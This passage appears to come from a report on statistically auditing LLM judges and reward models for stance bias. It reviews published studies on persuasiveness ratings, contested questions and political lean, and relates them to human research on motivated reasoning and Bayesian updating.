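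A sign test uses only the 22 topics with a consistent choice. If stance makes no difference, each is equally likely to favor either stance. The probability that 22 fair coin tosses split 17 to 5 or more unevenly is 1.7%, so the result is significant at the 5% level. The other 38 topics still count in the estimate of the effect.

The same calculation works for a judge that passes or fails each memo. The auditor counts the topics where only the agreeing memo passed and the topics where only the opposing memo passed, and ignores the rest. This is McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used to compare pairs of judges on the same items. If there are several pairs per topic, neither test can treat them as separate observations, so the auditor should average the 1s, 0.5s and 0s within each topic and analyse the averages in the same way as score gaps.

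Audits that use pairwise choices still need many topics. In this example, the SD of the topic values is 0.29 and the 95% interval for the stance effect runs from about 0.03 to 0.17. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take about 260 topics.

A bootstrap gives an interval without assuming that the gaps follow a particular distribution. The computer draws 50 topics at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all the pairs and scores for each topic. It then calculates the average gap, repeats both steps 10,000 times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. Drawing individual scores instead would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. The bootstrap is convenient for statistics such as medians, but like the clustered standard error, it tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few topics.

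A mixed model estimates the effect and the different sources of variation together. For a judge that scores memos on left and right positions, the gap for pair j on topic i could be

$$d_{ij}=\beta+\delta p_i+\tau_i+\omega_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here dᵢⱼ is the left score minus the right score, β and δ are the leans towards the left and towards the judge's own view, as before, and pᵢ is +1 for a prior on the left and −1 for a prior on the right. The terms τ, ω and ε are the variation across topics, wordings and runs. Their standard deviations are t, w and, when each side is scored once, s√2. The model can handle topics with different numbers of pairs, and the auditor can add other variables, such as a difference in word count.

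Keller and colleagues recommend mixed models as one option for analysing benchmarks. In NIST's tests on 22 language models, mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions about the data. They also show how consistent the results are. According to NIST, a group of language models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set of logic questions. Compared with the logic questions, the language models answered each table question more consistently, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Similarly, two judges could have the same average stance effect even if one leans slightly on every topic and the other leans heavily on a few.

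An auditor may want to name those few topics, which requires a correction for multiple tests. If a judge has no lean, testing 50 topics separately at the 5% level gives a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results instead of the chance of any false alarm. For five topics with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30, two are significant under Holm's method and four under Benjamini–Hochberg.

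Testing a single topic also requires several pairs of memos on that topic. With only one pair, a thousand repeated scores can show that the judge scores one memo higher on average, but the reason could be the writing rather than the stance. The average effect over all topics needs no correction for multiple comparisons if the auditor named it as the main result before seeing the scores.

Whichever method the auditor uses, the report should give the estimate, its standard error or interval, and the number of both topics and pairs. Another NIST document, a draft on automated evaluations, also recommends standard errors or confidence intervals, according to the trade publication Executive Gov.

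### Absolute gaps and the noise floor

Sometimes the auditor doesn't know which way the judge leans, as with most reward models. Averaging the size of the gaps without their signs prevents leans in opposite directions, which could otherwise cancel, from doing so, but this average is above zero even for a judge with no bias.

Suppose the judge has no lean, the memos are perfectly matched, and repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.6. The gap between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.85. Positive and negative gaps cancel, so the average gap is zero, but the average size of a gap, ignoring its sign, is about 0.68 points. An auditor who reported 0.68 as the judge's bias would be mistaking random variation in the scores for a lean.

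The noise floor would also be 0.68 here. Subtracting it correctly leaves zero for the unbiased judge but understates the bias of a biased judge. If the judge leans by exactly one point on every topic, in either direction, the average absolute gap is 1.10, and subtracting 0.68 leaves only 0.42. It's better to subtract the average squares. The average squared gap is 1.72 and the average squared difference between repeated scores is 0.72. Subtracting them leaves 1.00, whose square root is the one-point lean.

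Scoring the same memo repeatedly doesn't capture differences in writing between memos, however. With w = 0.8 and no stance effect, the average absolute gap would be 0.93, and the part above the noise floor would come from those differences. A stricter control measures the score gaps between pairs of separately written memos that take the same side and deserve the same grade, so that only the writing differs.

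*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* applies the same idea to changed verdicts. The researchers sent each original prompt twice and also sent versions with an irrelevant change, such as a fake citation. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on the plain repeat from the share that changed on the altered prompt, and called the difference the excess.

The excess can underestimate the citation's effect, because chance can reverse a change that the citation caused. Suppose chance alone changes 10 verdicts in 100 and the citation alone would change 20. Chance reverses about 2 of those 20 and changes about 8 of the other 80. The auditor sees 26 changed verdicts, and subtracting the 10 expected from chance leaves an excess of 16 instead of 20. As long as chance changes verdicts equally often on both kinds of prompt, the excess never overestimates the effect.

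### Showing that a bias is too small to matter

A result that isn't significant is weak evidence that a judge is fair. Suppose an auditor tests 12 topics and finds an average gap of 0.3 points with an SD of 1.5. The 95% interval runs from −0.65 to 1.25. That range includes both zero and a lean of more than a point, so 12 topics are too few to support a developer's claim that the judge is even-handed.

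Equivalence testing asks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Before the audit, the auditor sets a smallest effect of interest, such as 0.3 points. One test checks whether the true effect is below +0.3 and another checks whether it is above −0.3, each at the 5% level. If both succeed, the auditor can claim that there is no material bias on average. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.3 and +0.3. (The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% on its side.)

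With 442 topics, an SD of 1.5 and an average gap of 0.08, the 90% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.20, which supports the claim. With an average gap of 0.20, the interval would run from 0.08 to 0.32, so the judge's lean would be statistically significant but might or might not be large enough to matter.

Showing equivalence takes slightly more topics than detecting a lean. If the true effect is zero and the auditor wants an 80% chance of showing equivalence, the 7.85 in the sample-size rule becomes 8.56. With an SD of 1.5, the audit needs 78 topics for a margin of 0.5 and 482 for a margin of 0.2. It needs more if the judge has a real lean within the margin.

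The study of changed verdicts shows how much the margin matters. It mainly tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The models were run on 13,251 altered prompts covering 12 tests, such as swapping the order of two answers or rewriting one in an angry tone. None of the tests swapped the answers' stance, but the statistical problem is the same.

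In 11 of the 12 tests, any change of verdict was a mistake. With eight models, this gave 88 combinations of model and test, and 81 of them showed significantly more changed verdicts than expected by chance after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The researchers called an effect a bias only if its whole 95% interval was above 0.05, or five changed verdicts in 100 beyond chance, and 43 combinations met that rule. Six of the eight models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on one of the two sets of prompts, so a handful of changed verdicts was enough for significance. For example, notes about an assistant's identity changed about 2 verdicts in 100 for a model called Jev, with an interval from 1 to 4. This effect was significant, but its whole interval was below the threshold of 5 in 100.

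The study also reports counts for other margins, which total 65 of the 88 combinations at 0.02 and 30 at 0.10. The number of biases therefore more than doubled between the two margins, so an auditor who chose the margin after seeing the data could make the models look much better or worse.

Noise can make a judge look fair under this rule. Solar Decide, the model with the fewest biases, changed about one verdict in ten when the researchers repeated a prompt from that set. Seven of its 12 tests were unclear because its intervals were wide enough to include the margin. An unclear result means more data is needed, and an auditor shouldn't count it as a pass.

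A judge can also have a lean that matters in training but doesn't change its verdicts. On four of the tests, the typical model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. If a developer uses the probability as a reward, the audit's margin should be on the probability.

The margin should depend on how the judge will be used. For a reward model, it can be chosen using the idealised training formula given earlier. If the adviser starts out equally likely to write either memo and the developer will tolerate a shift to 55% against 45%, the largest acceptable reward gap is λ × ln(55/45), or about 0.2 when λ = 1. For a ranking judge, the margin could be the size of gap that would change which of two typical answers wins.

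Passing an equivalence test on the average does not rule out gaps on individual topics. If the average effect is exactly zero but t = 1, about a third of topics will have a true gap of more than one point in either direction. An auditor who cares about individual topics should set a second margin for t, estimate t with the mixed model, and report its interval alongside the average.

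## What audits have found

The published work closest to the audit described so far is by Zahraei and colleagues. They had 15 models rate the persuasiveness of claims and arguments from 1 to 7, and collected human ratings as a baseline. Their simplest test uses minimal pairs, each made up of a harmful or false claim and its negation. Neither comes with a supporting argument, so a judge that is rating argument quality should give both about the same low score.

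### Bare claims

Every model gave the negated claims higher scores on average. The study's project page lists 12 of the 15 models, with these average gaps on harmful claims under the first of four prompts:

| Model | Negated minus original |
|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | +2.56 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | +2.51 |
| Tulu-3-8B, after its second training stage | +2.44 |
| Tulu-3-8B, after its first training stage | +1.97 |
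| Gemma-2-9B | +1.86 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +1.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | +1.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.78 |

These gaps average 1.80 points, or 30% of the distance from 1 to 7. The five-point gap on the bleach claims is nearly three times the average. Larger models don't do better. The two Gemma models have almost the same gap, Qwen2.5-32B has a wider gap than Qwen2.5-7B, and DeepSeek v3.2, which is far larger than the 7-to-9-billion-parameter models, has the second-widest gap in the table.

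Even the smallest gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If a model rated all 348 harmful claims in the dataset and its gaps had a standard deviation of two points, the standard error would be about 0.11. A preference for corrective wording is a bigger concern, because it could also produce these gaps.

Zahraei and colleagues also found that a bare assertion that fits a model's training can score higher than a well-written argument for the opposite view, even under a prompt to judge only the rhetoric. The better-written argument scored lower, so differences in writing quality can't explain the gap, and correcting for them would widen it.

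The human ratings help show which of two scores is wrong. For the bleach claims, the wrong score was the 6 given to the negation. A model trained with a judge like this could learn that it doesn't need to give reasons for views the judge already accepts.

"Persuasive" can mean well argued or likely to convince someone, and a familiar truth may convince people without any argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses the second meaning. It has a model read a post and a reply and predict whether the reply would change the poster's view, then compares the prediction with a human label. A judge could do well on that test and still give opposing claims very different scores when they are stated without argument.

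### Essays, debates and documents

Most judges grade longer texts, so Zahraei and colleagues ran three more tests with seven models on 200 claims, half of them misinformation and half harmful stereotypes. In the essay test, the models rated well-written essays with the same structure but different conclusions. In the debate test, they scored two speeches with the same structure, one for the true side and one for the false side, with the positions swapped as a control. In the fact-checking test, each model judged a claim after receiving an authoritative document that supported it.

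The project page gives results for five models on each test. On harmful stereotypes, essays lost between 0.24 and 3.40 points for their conclusion, with an average of 1.69. Speeches for the true side gained between 0.36 and 2.22 points, with an average of 1.34. The next table shows the four models with a published figure on all the tests. The page doesn't give the scale for either test, so comparing models within a column is safer than comparing columns.

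| Model | Claims (harmful) | Essays (harmful) | Debates (harmful) | Fact-checking (misinformation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 | 39% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 89% |

In the table, a positive gap favours the accepted view. The last column is the study's measure of how far a model's own belief overrode the document.

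The four models look almost equally biased on one-sentence claims but very different on essays. OLMo-3-7B was slightly more biased than GPT-4o mini on one-sentence claims, but its essay gap was less than a third as large. Llama-3.1-8B barely penalised essays for their conclusions, yet its belief overrode the document about as much as Gemma's did. Bias on one task is therefore weak evidence of bias on another, even for the same model and similar claims.

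A small essay gap could also mean that a model gives most essays similar scores whatever they contain. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B's scores for good and bad essays with the same conclusion would show whether it was fair or just insensitive to quality. The small gaps are not stable either, since OLMo's debate gap rose from 0.36 to 2.86 when the prompt asked for explicit reasoning.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes how judges of question answering can rely on their own knowledge instead of the reference answer, a failure similar to the fact-checking result. If the rubric says to grade against the reference, this is an error even when the judge is factually correct.

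### What the judges wrote about their scores

Zahraei and colleagues then examined the reasons that eight models gave for their ratings. They selected cases where a bare assertion got a 5 or higher, and sorted these failures into three kinds.

In 1% of the failures, the model named a source that the text didn't contain. For example, one model praised the single sentence "Vaccines do not cause autism" for citing studies by the National Academy of Sciences. In another 11%, the model referred vaguely to expert opinion or a scientific consensus that the text never mentioned. In the remaining 88%, the model wrote that the text lacked evidence but still gave it a high score. One model gave a 6 to the statement that you can't tell people's sexual orientation from how they look or act. It wrote that the claim "lacks supporting evidence or elaboration" but is a generally accepted truth.

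The 88% is a share of the failures, not of all ratings, so it doesn't measure how often judges fail. It does show that an auditor can't clear a judge just by confirming that its explanations mention the weakness. It would be more useful to compare the scores when the explanations mention the same flaw in memos on both sides. If the judge writes "no evidence" about both memos but gives one a 6 and the other a 2, the explanation doesn't account for the difference.

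These models mention the flaw but don't deduct points for it, whereas Mahoney's referees often missed an error when they liked the results. Pointing out flaws to the models would probably do little because they already list them, though it might have helped the referees.

Zahraei and colleagues call this a failure of values rather than reasoning. The explanations can't show whether that is right, because a model's written reasons may not reflect what produced its score. A model could also mention the missing evidence and give a 6 without contradicting itself if it takes "persuasive" to mean "easy to believe". The gap persisted when the model was told to judge only rhetoric, which is evidence against this reading but doesn't rule it out, because the model may not have followed the instruction.

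A judge can also confirm evidence and then score the work against it because of a belief planted in the prompt. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges with access to a database both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. The judge that had also read a false warning attributed to an expert failed the work with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. This suggests that letting a judge check the facts itself may not be enough, though it isn't a stance effect, because the belief didn't come from the judge's training.

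### Where in training the gap appears

Tulu-3 is useful for tracing the gap because its developers released the model after each stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Then, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it earns rewards for answers that a program confirms are correct, such as solutions to maths problems. Zahraei and colleagues ran the claim test after each stage.

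| Stage | Misinformation, first prompt | Misinformation, mean of four prompts | Harmful claims, mean of four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +2.44 | +2.43 | +1.88 |
| DPO | +3.29 | +3.24 | +2.40 |
| RLVR | +3.14 | +3.17 | +2.41 |

More than three quarters of the final gap was already there after SFT, though measurements at the three stages can't separate the effect of SFT from that of the earlier training on general text. During DPO, the gap grew on average by about a third for misinformation and by 28% for harmful claims, then hardly changed. Zahraei and colleagues call DPO the critical amplification stage, which fairly describes the increase.

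They also attribute the gap to the training data rather than the training method, because it persists through all three stages. This doesn't follow, since both the data and the method changed from stage to stage. A crossed design would separate them, for example by training on each of several preference datasets with both DPO and another method. It would also help to check whether DPO made the model's scores more extreme in general. If the score difference between good and bad arguments on the same side also grew by a third, the larger stance gap might just reflect wider use of the scale.

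Zahraei and colleagues also draw evidence about data from two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. WildJailbreak has 42 examples that teach a model to refuse claims of white superiority, WildGuardMix has 157, and neither has any for claims of Black superiority. They link this imbalance to results from RevealQA, a set of 2,947 pairs of sentences that cover 81 social groups and differ only in their subject. For example, Gemma-2-9B gave a 7 to "Black people should be allowed to own property" and a 1 to the same sentence about white people.

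Subject swaps are useful because a model will often rate a statement about one group when it refuses to compare two groups directly. The imbalance is a plausible cause, but the page names OLMo, not Gemma, as a model trained on such data. The property example may also depend on history, since only the sentence about Black people recalls a real denial of rights. Training the same model on balanced and unbalanced versions of the data would be a better test.

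### Contested questions

All of these gaps come from claims with an accepted answer. The No-Consensus study by Radharapu and colleagues examined what judges do when people disagree. Copies of the same model wrote and judged the answers. Each answer was up to 100 words long, and each format had three rounds of judging.

They measured neutrality, the share of cases in which the judge declared a tie or gave both answers the same score. For comparison, they also asked each model the question directly, allowing a neutral reply, and had copies of the model debate it in front of a judge. The table shows neutrality on the 100 public controversies from ProCon, the part of the benchmark closest to policy advice.

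| Model | Answering directly | Pointwise judge | Pairwise judge | Debate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 18% | 1% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 23% | 18% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 32% | 0.3% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 26% | 0.3% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 30% | 13% | 38% |

The pattern is similar but less extreme across the benchmark. Averaged over the ten datasets, the models were neutral in 61% to 88% of their direct answers, 29% to 61% of pointwise judgments and 0.3% to 13% of pairwise judgments. A model that usually gives neutral answers when asked directly can still rank one side's answer above the other's in almost every pairwise comparison.

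An even-handed judge can produce few ties, so a low tie rate is not a stance effect, although Radharapu and colleagues interpret it as judges taking a stance. If an even-handed judge gives each answer an 8 or a 9 with equal probability, the scores will differ half the time. A pairwise judge that always picks the first answer has a neutrality of zero but favors neither stance, and the study didn't show judges every pair in both orders.

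In pointwise scoring, the winning answer scored 1.13 points more than the losing one, averaged over all pairs regardless of which side won. A judge with no lean would produce the same average gap if its repeated scores of one answer had a standard deviation of one point. Without a measured noise floor, we can't say how much of this gap came from stance either.

Some of the study's other evidence does depend on which side won. For moral, causal and text-inference questions, Radharapu and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with the split among human raters. Pairwise judges were more consistent over the three rounds than pointwise judges, but their verdicts were further from the human split. The sample transcripts also suggest particular leans, such as preferring vegetarianism for health and environmental reasons, or answering "no" to scientific questions where the evidence is mixed. Consistent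 verdicts could still result from the order in which a pair was presented, though, if that order was the same in all three rounds.

When the same model writes both sides and judges them, a preference for its own writing can't favour either side. But if the model argues better for one side, the judge may be rewarding better writing. The debate test partly addresses this by combining different debaters and judges. Each judge's tie rate stayed about the same whichever models debated, which Radharapu and colleagues take as a sign that judges keep their initial stance. However, a judge could declare ties 20% of the time with every set of debaters and still choose different winners in the other 80%. Reporting how often the same side won would show whether judges keep their stance.

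The study also doesn't identify the judge's prior on most of these questions, because the models usually chose the neutral reply.

GPT-4o's scores are harder to reconcile with a strong lean when the answers are just "yes" and "no". With these answers, its tie rate on the ProCon questions rose from 18% to 98% in pairwise scoring and from 23% to 95% in pointwise scoring. However, 584 of the 600 pointwise scores were 1s, so the pointwise ties are weak evidence that it was even-handed.

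GPT-4o tied one-word answers much less often on questions that may have a better answer. On ConflictingQA, which includes the question about Adam and Eve, it tied on 77% of pairs in pairwise judging and 55% in pointwise. On the text-inference questions, it tied on only 7% of pairs. This pattern fits the large gaps that Zahraei and colleagues found for false and harmful claims, but the studies used different rubrics, and a full sentence gives a judge more to score than "yes".

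### Reward models and political statements

The evidence about reward models comes from tests on a fixed left-right axis. In 2024, Fulay and colleagues scored the TwinViews-13k pairs with three open reward models trained on ordinary human preference data (one from the OpenAssistant project, one from the RAFT project, and UltraRM). All three gave left-leaning statements higher average scores than right-leaning ones. Because the models use different scales, Fulay and colleagues divided each gap by the standard deviation of that model's scores.

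The lean was larger in larger models. The three models had different training data and methods, so size may not be the reason. With only three models, there is also a one-in-six chance that the lean would increase with model size by accident.

The researchers got better evidence about the effect of size from reward models they trained themselves. They took three models from the open Pythia family, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each one separately on four datasets of true and false statements. The datasets covered facts about people and places from Wikipedia, school science, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts written by language models. Of the 12 resulting reward models, 11 scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The researchers had expected that rewarding truth would leave little room for political preference.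 The lean usually grew with model size here too, although all the models came from one family.

Fulay and colleagues tested whether political content or writing style in the training data explained the lean. Political content was rare, at about 2% of the misconceptions set and under 1% of the others, and the lean appeared even after they removed that content. To check whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a style, such as more frequent use of "not", they trained a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. This model reproduced the lean on the facts written by language models, so style may explain the lean in that set. Its results showed no clear relationship with the lean on the other three sets.

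One possible explanation is that Pythia learned to associate truth with certain political views in its earlier training. Another is that the TwinViews statements may be uneven in strength or tone. Training the same models on a task unrelated to truth, such as preferring shorter sentences, would show whether the result has anything to do with truth. The 12 results are not fully independent, because they share three base models and one set of political statements.

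#### Differences between topics

The lean varied a lot by topic. Fulay and colleagues used a regression to estimate a general lean and an adjustment for each topic. The table shows the lean on six of their 15 topics, which is the sum of these two estimates, measured as left score minus right score.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | +1.37 | +0.07 |
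| Animal rights | +1.36 | +0.01 |
| Infrastructure | +1.08 | +0.04 |
| Labour unions | +0.67 | +0.23 |
| Death penalty | +0.48 | −0.15 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

(The two columns use different reward scales, so only the signs and the order of topics are comparable.)

In the paper's table caption, any adjustment towards the right counts as a preference for conservative statements, so the two numbers have to be added to show which side the models favour. On immigration, the ordinary models adjusted 0.17 points towards the right but still favoured the left by 0.35 points. Taxation is the only one of the 15 topics on which their lean reversed.

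The ordinary models' reversal on taxation is weak. Their estimated lean is −0.13, only about one standard error from zero. That standard error, about 0.12, is calculated from the published ones, assuming that the estimates for different topics are independent. The truth-trained models' reversals are three standard errors from zero on taxation and nearly nine on the death penalty. The repetition in TwinViews probably makes these standard errors too small, but the death penalty result is unlikely to be chance.

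Fulay and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, and no direct replication of the TwinViews comparison on current reward models appears to have been published. Among later studies of reward models' values, *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examines whose opinions the models reward, including how well they match the preferences of different social groups. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), which cites Fulay and colleagues, traces value biases to the pretrained models that developers start from. This would fit a lean that appears even after training on plain facts.

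### How the evidence compares

| Test | Type of pair | Control for quality | Control for order | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zahraei and colleagues, claims | Minimal pairs made by negation | Almost identical wording, human ratings | Not needed for single scores | Mostly small open models from 2024 and 2025, plus GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek v3.2 |
| Zahraei and colleagues, essays and debates | Mirrored pairs | Same structure on both sides | Positions swapped in debates | Seven models, including GPT-4o mini and several small open models |
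| Radharapu and colleagues | Mirrored pairs of up to 100 words | Word limit, and a check that neither side conceded | Alternated in half of the cases for judges, both orders for debates | Five models from 2023 and 2024 |
| Fulay and colleagues | Opposing statements of about one sentence | Matched topics, and checks of political direction | Not needed for single scores | Reward models from 2023, and Pythia |

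The strongest evidence of a stance effect comes from claims with the clearest right answers, where a judge also has the most reason to use its knowledge. On contested questions, there is good evidence that judges favor one side, but little evidence that it is the side they agree with. None of these tests combines contested questions, a separate measurement of the judge's prior view, and human checks that both answers are equally good.

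### Judges from 2026

No stance-swap audit of the leading judges of 2026 appears to have been published either. The nearest study is *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 27,828 answers and scored their political stance. The two judges gave the same label 93.9% of the time, and their stance scores had a correlation of 0.92. This gives some support for using a model to check that each memo in an audit supports its intended side. But the judges did not grade the quality of the answers. Two judges that agree on which memo supports the congestion charge could still both give it a higher grade because of that stance.

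The two judges also disagreed on very short answers. They scored some one-word replies about Nazism so differently that one estimated effect, for the assistant Grok, changed sign depending on which judge's scores the researchers used.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) also uses judges to measure political content. They read 20 role-play scenarios, on topics such as forming a union at work, and score the political values a model expresses and how firmly it commits to them. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* does test for bias in grading, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a recent Skywork reward model were both highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases it tested. These include length, appeals to authority and the order of the answers, but none involves reversing an answer's stance.

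Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of judges and found that upgrades had uneven effects. Moving from the 1.7-billion to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave a robust improvement, but later increases in size did not, nor did moving from one MiniMax release to the next. Stronger judges had less position and length bias, though they still had some. Stance bias may not follow the same pattern. Newer judges could lean less than the models in the table or just as much, so each one has to be tested.

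## Telling bias from the proper use of knowledge

A developer whose judge shows a stance effect can object that the judge used its knowledge properly. If a memo claims that bleach cures COVID-19, something is probably wrong with the studies it cites, and a good grader would mark them down. This objection is serious because Zahraei and colleagues found the clearest gaps on claims of this kind, where one side is false.

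### Why a surprising result makes a study look worse

Suppose a memo cites a study of a city's congestion charge, and the judge has to rate the study's quality. Before seeing the result, the judge assigns a 90% probability to such charges cutting traffic and a 70% probability to the study being reliable. A reliable study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unreliable one 50% of the time.

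If the study found that traffic fell, a reliable study would have produced that result with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the study is reliable is now

$$\frac{0.7\times0.82}{0.7\times0.82+0.3\times0.5}=0.79$$

If the study found that traffic didn't fall, 0.18 replaces 0.82 and the answer is 0.46. Both studies use the same methods, but the judge should rate the second much lower. The difference grows with the judge's confidence.

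| Confidence that charges cut traffic | Reliability if traffic fell | Reliability if traffic didn't fall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 46% |
| 99% | 81% | 34% |

This calculation does not depend on a preference for congestion charges to work. The judge marks the study down but still uses it as evidence, so its confidence that charges cut traffic falls from 90% to 72%.

The argument works only if the judge has some doubt about the study. If the memo described the methods so fully that the judge was 98% sure of the study's reliability beforehand, the two ratings would be 99% and 95%. The argument also can't explain the gap between the scores for the bare claims about bleach, because those claims cite no studies whose reliability the judge could doubt.

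### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with people. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates over time and the other across neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. After reading the details and some criticisms, the students rated each study from −8 to 8.

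In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people online. The table gives the average ratings of how well each study was done.

| Study's finding | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| It doesn't | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |
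| **Gap** | **3.1** | **−1.8** | **3.24** | **−2.81** |

In both experiments, each camp gave the better rating to the study it agreed with. The calculation shows that a rational reader could do the same.

The students also reported that the two studies together had strengthened their original views, by 1.5 points among supporters and 1.7 among opponents. This is harder to reconcile with rational updating, because both groups had read the same evidence. But the students were estimating how much their own views had changed, and there was no control group, since everyone read one study on each side.

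Guess and Coppock randomly assigned other participants to different combinations of studies, and found that people moved towards the evidence. After adjusting for earlier answers, each study that found no deterrent effect lowered belief in deterrence by about 0.31 points on a seven-point scale among those with the most extreme views, and by 0.24 among the rest. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) likewise concluded that people only occasionally become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. A low rating for a study is therefore poor evidence that the reader has ignored it.

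### Scientists and telepathy

Scientists also rate evidence more highly when it agrees with their beliefs. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) found this in two studies, one of advanced science students and one of practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Among the students, the effect was larger for those with stronger prior beliefs, as it is in the calculation.

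The controversy was over extrasensory perception. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post that summarises the second study, reports that Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists, of whom 38% replied, and 131 sceptics, of whom 30% replied. The respondents answered nine questions about a hypothetical telepathy experiment, each on a seven-point scale. Koehler varied the experiment's result and the quality of its methods, such as how well the experimenters had separated the person sending an image from the person trying to receive it.

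Both groups favoured results that matched their beliefs. The effect was slightly larger among the sceptics, though the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). A sceptic who gives telepathy a one-in-a-thousand chance has good reason to suspect a positive result. With the other numbers from the traffic example, that result would cut their estimate of the experiment's reliability from 70% to 32%. But a parapsychologist who is just as confident that telepathy exists could use the same formula to dismiss a negative result. Bayes' rule can't make up for starting with a bad belief. A judge that has picked up a false belief in training could therefore update perfectly and still give unfair grades.

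### Why swapping the conclusion can't settle it

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, call this kind of experiment "Outcome Switching", because the methods stay the same and the conclusion changes. They argue that it can't isolate political motivation, because the switch also changes other things that affect reasoning. For example, the new conclusion may be both less welcome to the reader and less plausible given what the reader already knows. A stance-swap audit has the same weakness.

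Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, describe much of this evidence as "symmetrically undiagnostic", meaning that it neither supports nor undermines the idea that people roughly follow Bayes' rule. They were replying to the philosopher Daniel Williams, who had cited such findings as evidence against that idea. Williams praised their reply in *Response to Ben Tappin and Stephen Gadsby* (2019). A Bayesian model can fit almost any set of ratings if the modeller has enough freedom to choose the prior beliefs.

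Researchers have since found designs that separate the explanations better. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) start from the fact that a rational reader should reach the same conclusion whatever order the information comes in. In their first experiment, participants learned which party tended to support a real ballot proposition either before or after reading reasons for or against it. As in the older studies, participants found reasons that fitted their prior beliefs more persuasive, but learning the party's position first made no difference to their final views.

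In the second experiment, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may produce motivated reasoning more than partisanship does. The test would be hard to use on language models, which can be sensitive to the order of their input for reasons unrelated to stance.

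Little and Nunnari also describe an experiment by Thaler (2024) that would be easier to adapt. Thaler asked people for the median of their beliefs about a quantity, then gave them a possibly false message that the true value was higher or lower than that median. Both messages were equally likely from the participant's point of view, so the direction gave no clue to whether the message was true. Participants still tended to trust the messages they wanted to be true.

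An auditor could ask the judge for its median estimate of how much a congestion charge cuts traffic. If the answer is 10%, one memo could cite a study that found a slightly larger cut and the other a study that found a slightly smaller one. If the judge then rates the first study higher, the reason can't be that the second result was less likely by the judge's own estimate. This method only works for questions about quantities, and the auditor should check that the median stays about the same when the question is reworded.

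Another option is to include a version of the study with its result removed, as Mahoney did for one group of referees. In the traffic example, the judge expects to read that traffic fell with a probability of 0.724. Weighting the two reliability ratings by how likely each result was gives

$$0.724\times0.793+0.276\times0.457=0.70$$

which is the rating before the result was known. This holds for any rational judge whose score is proportional to the chance that the study is reliable. An expected result should raise the score a little, and a surprising one should lower it a lot. If the score rises sharply when the judge sees the result it expected, the judge is giving credit for agreement.

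Mahoney's methodology ratings (3.4 with no results, 4.2 with favourable ones and 2.4 with unfavourable ones) fit this rule only if his referees thought a favourable result had about a 56% chance, which seems low for committed behaviourists. The 56% figure is very imprecise, though, because the groups were so small.

### What the rubric asks for

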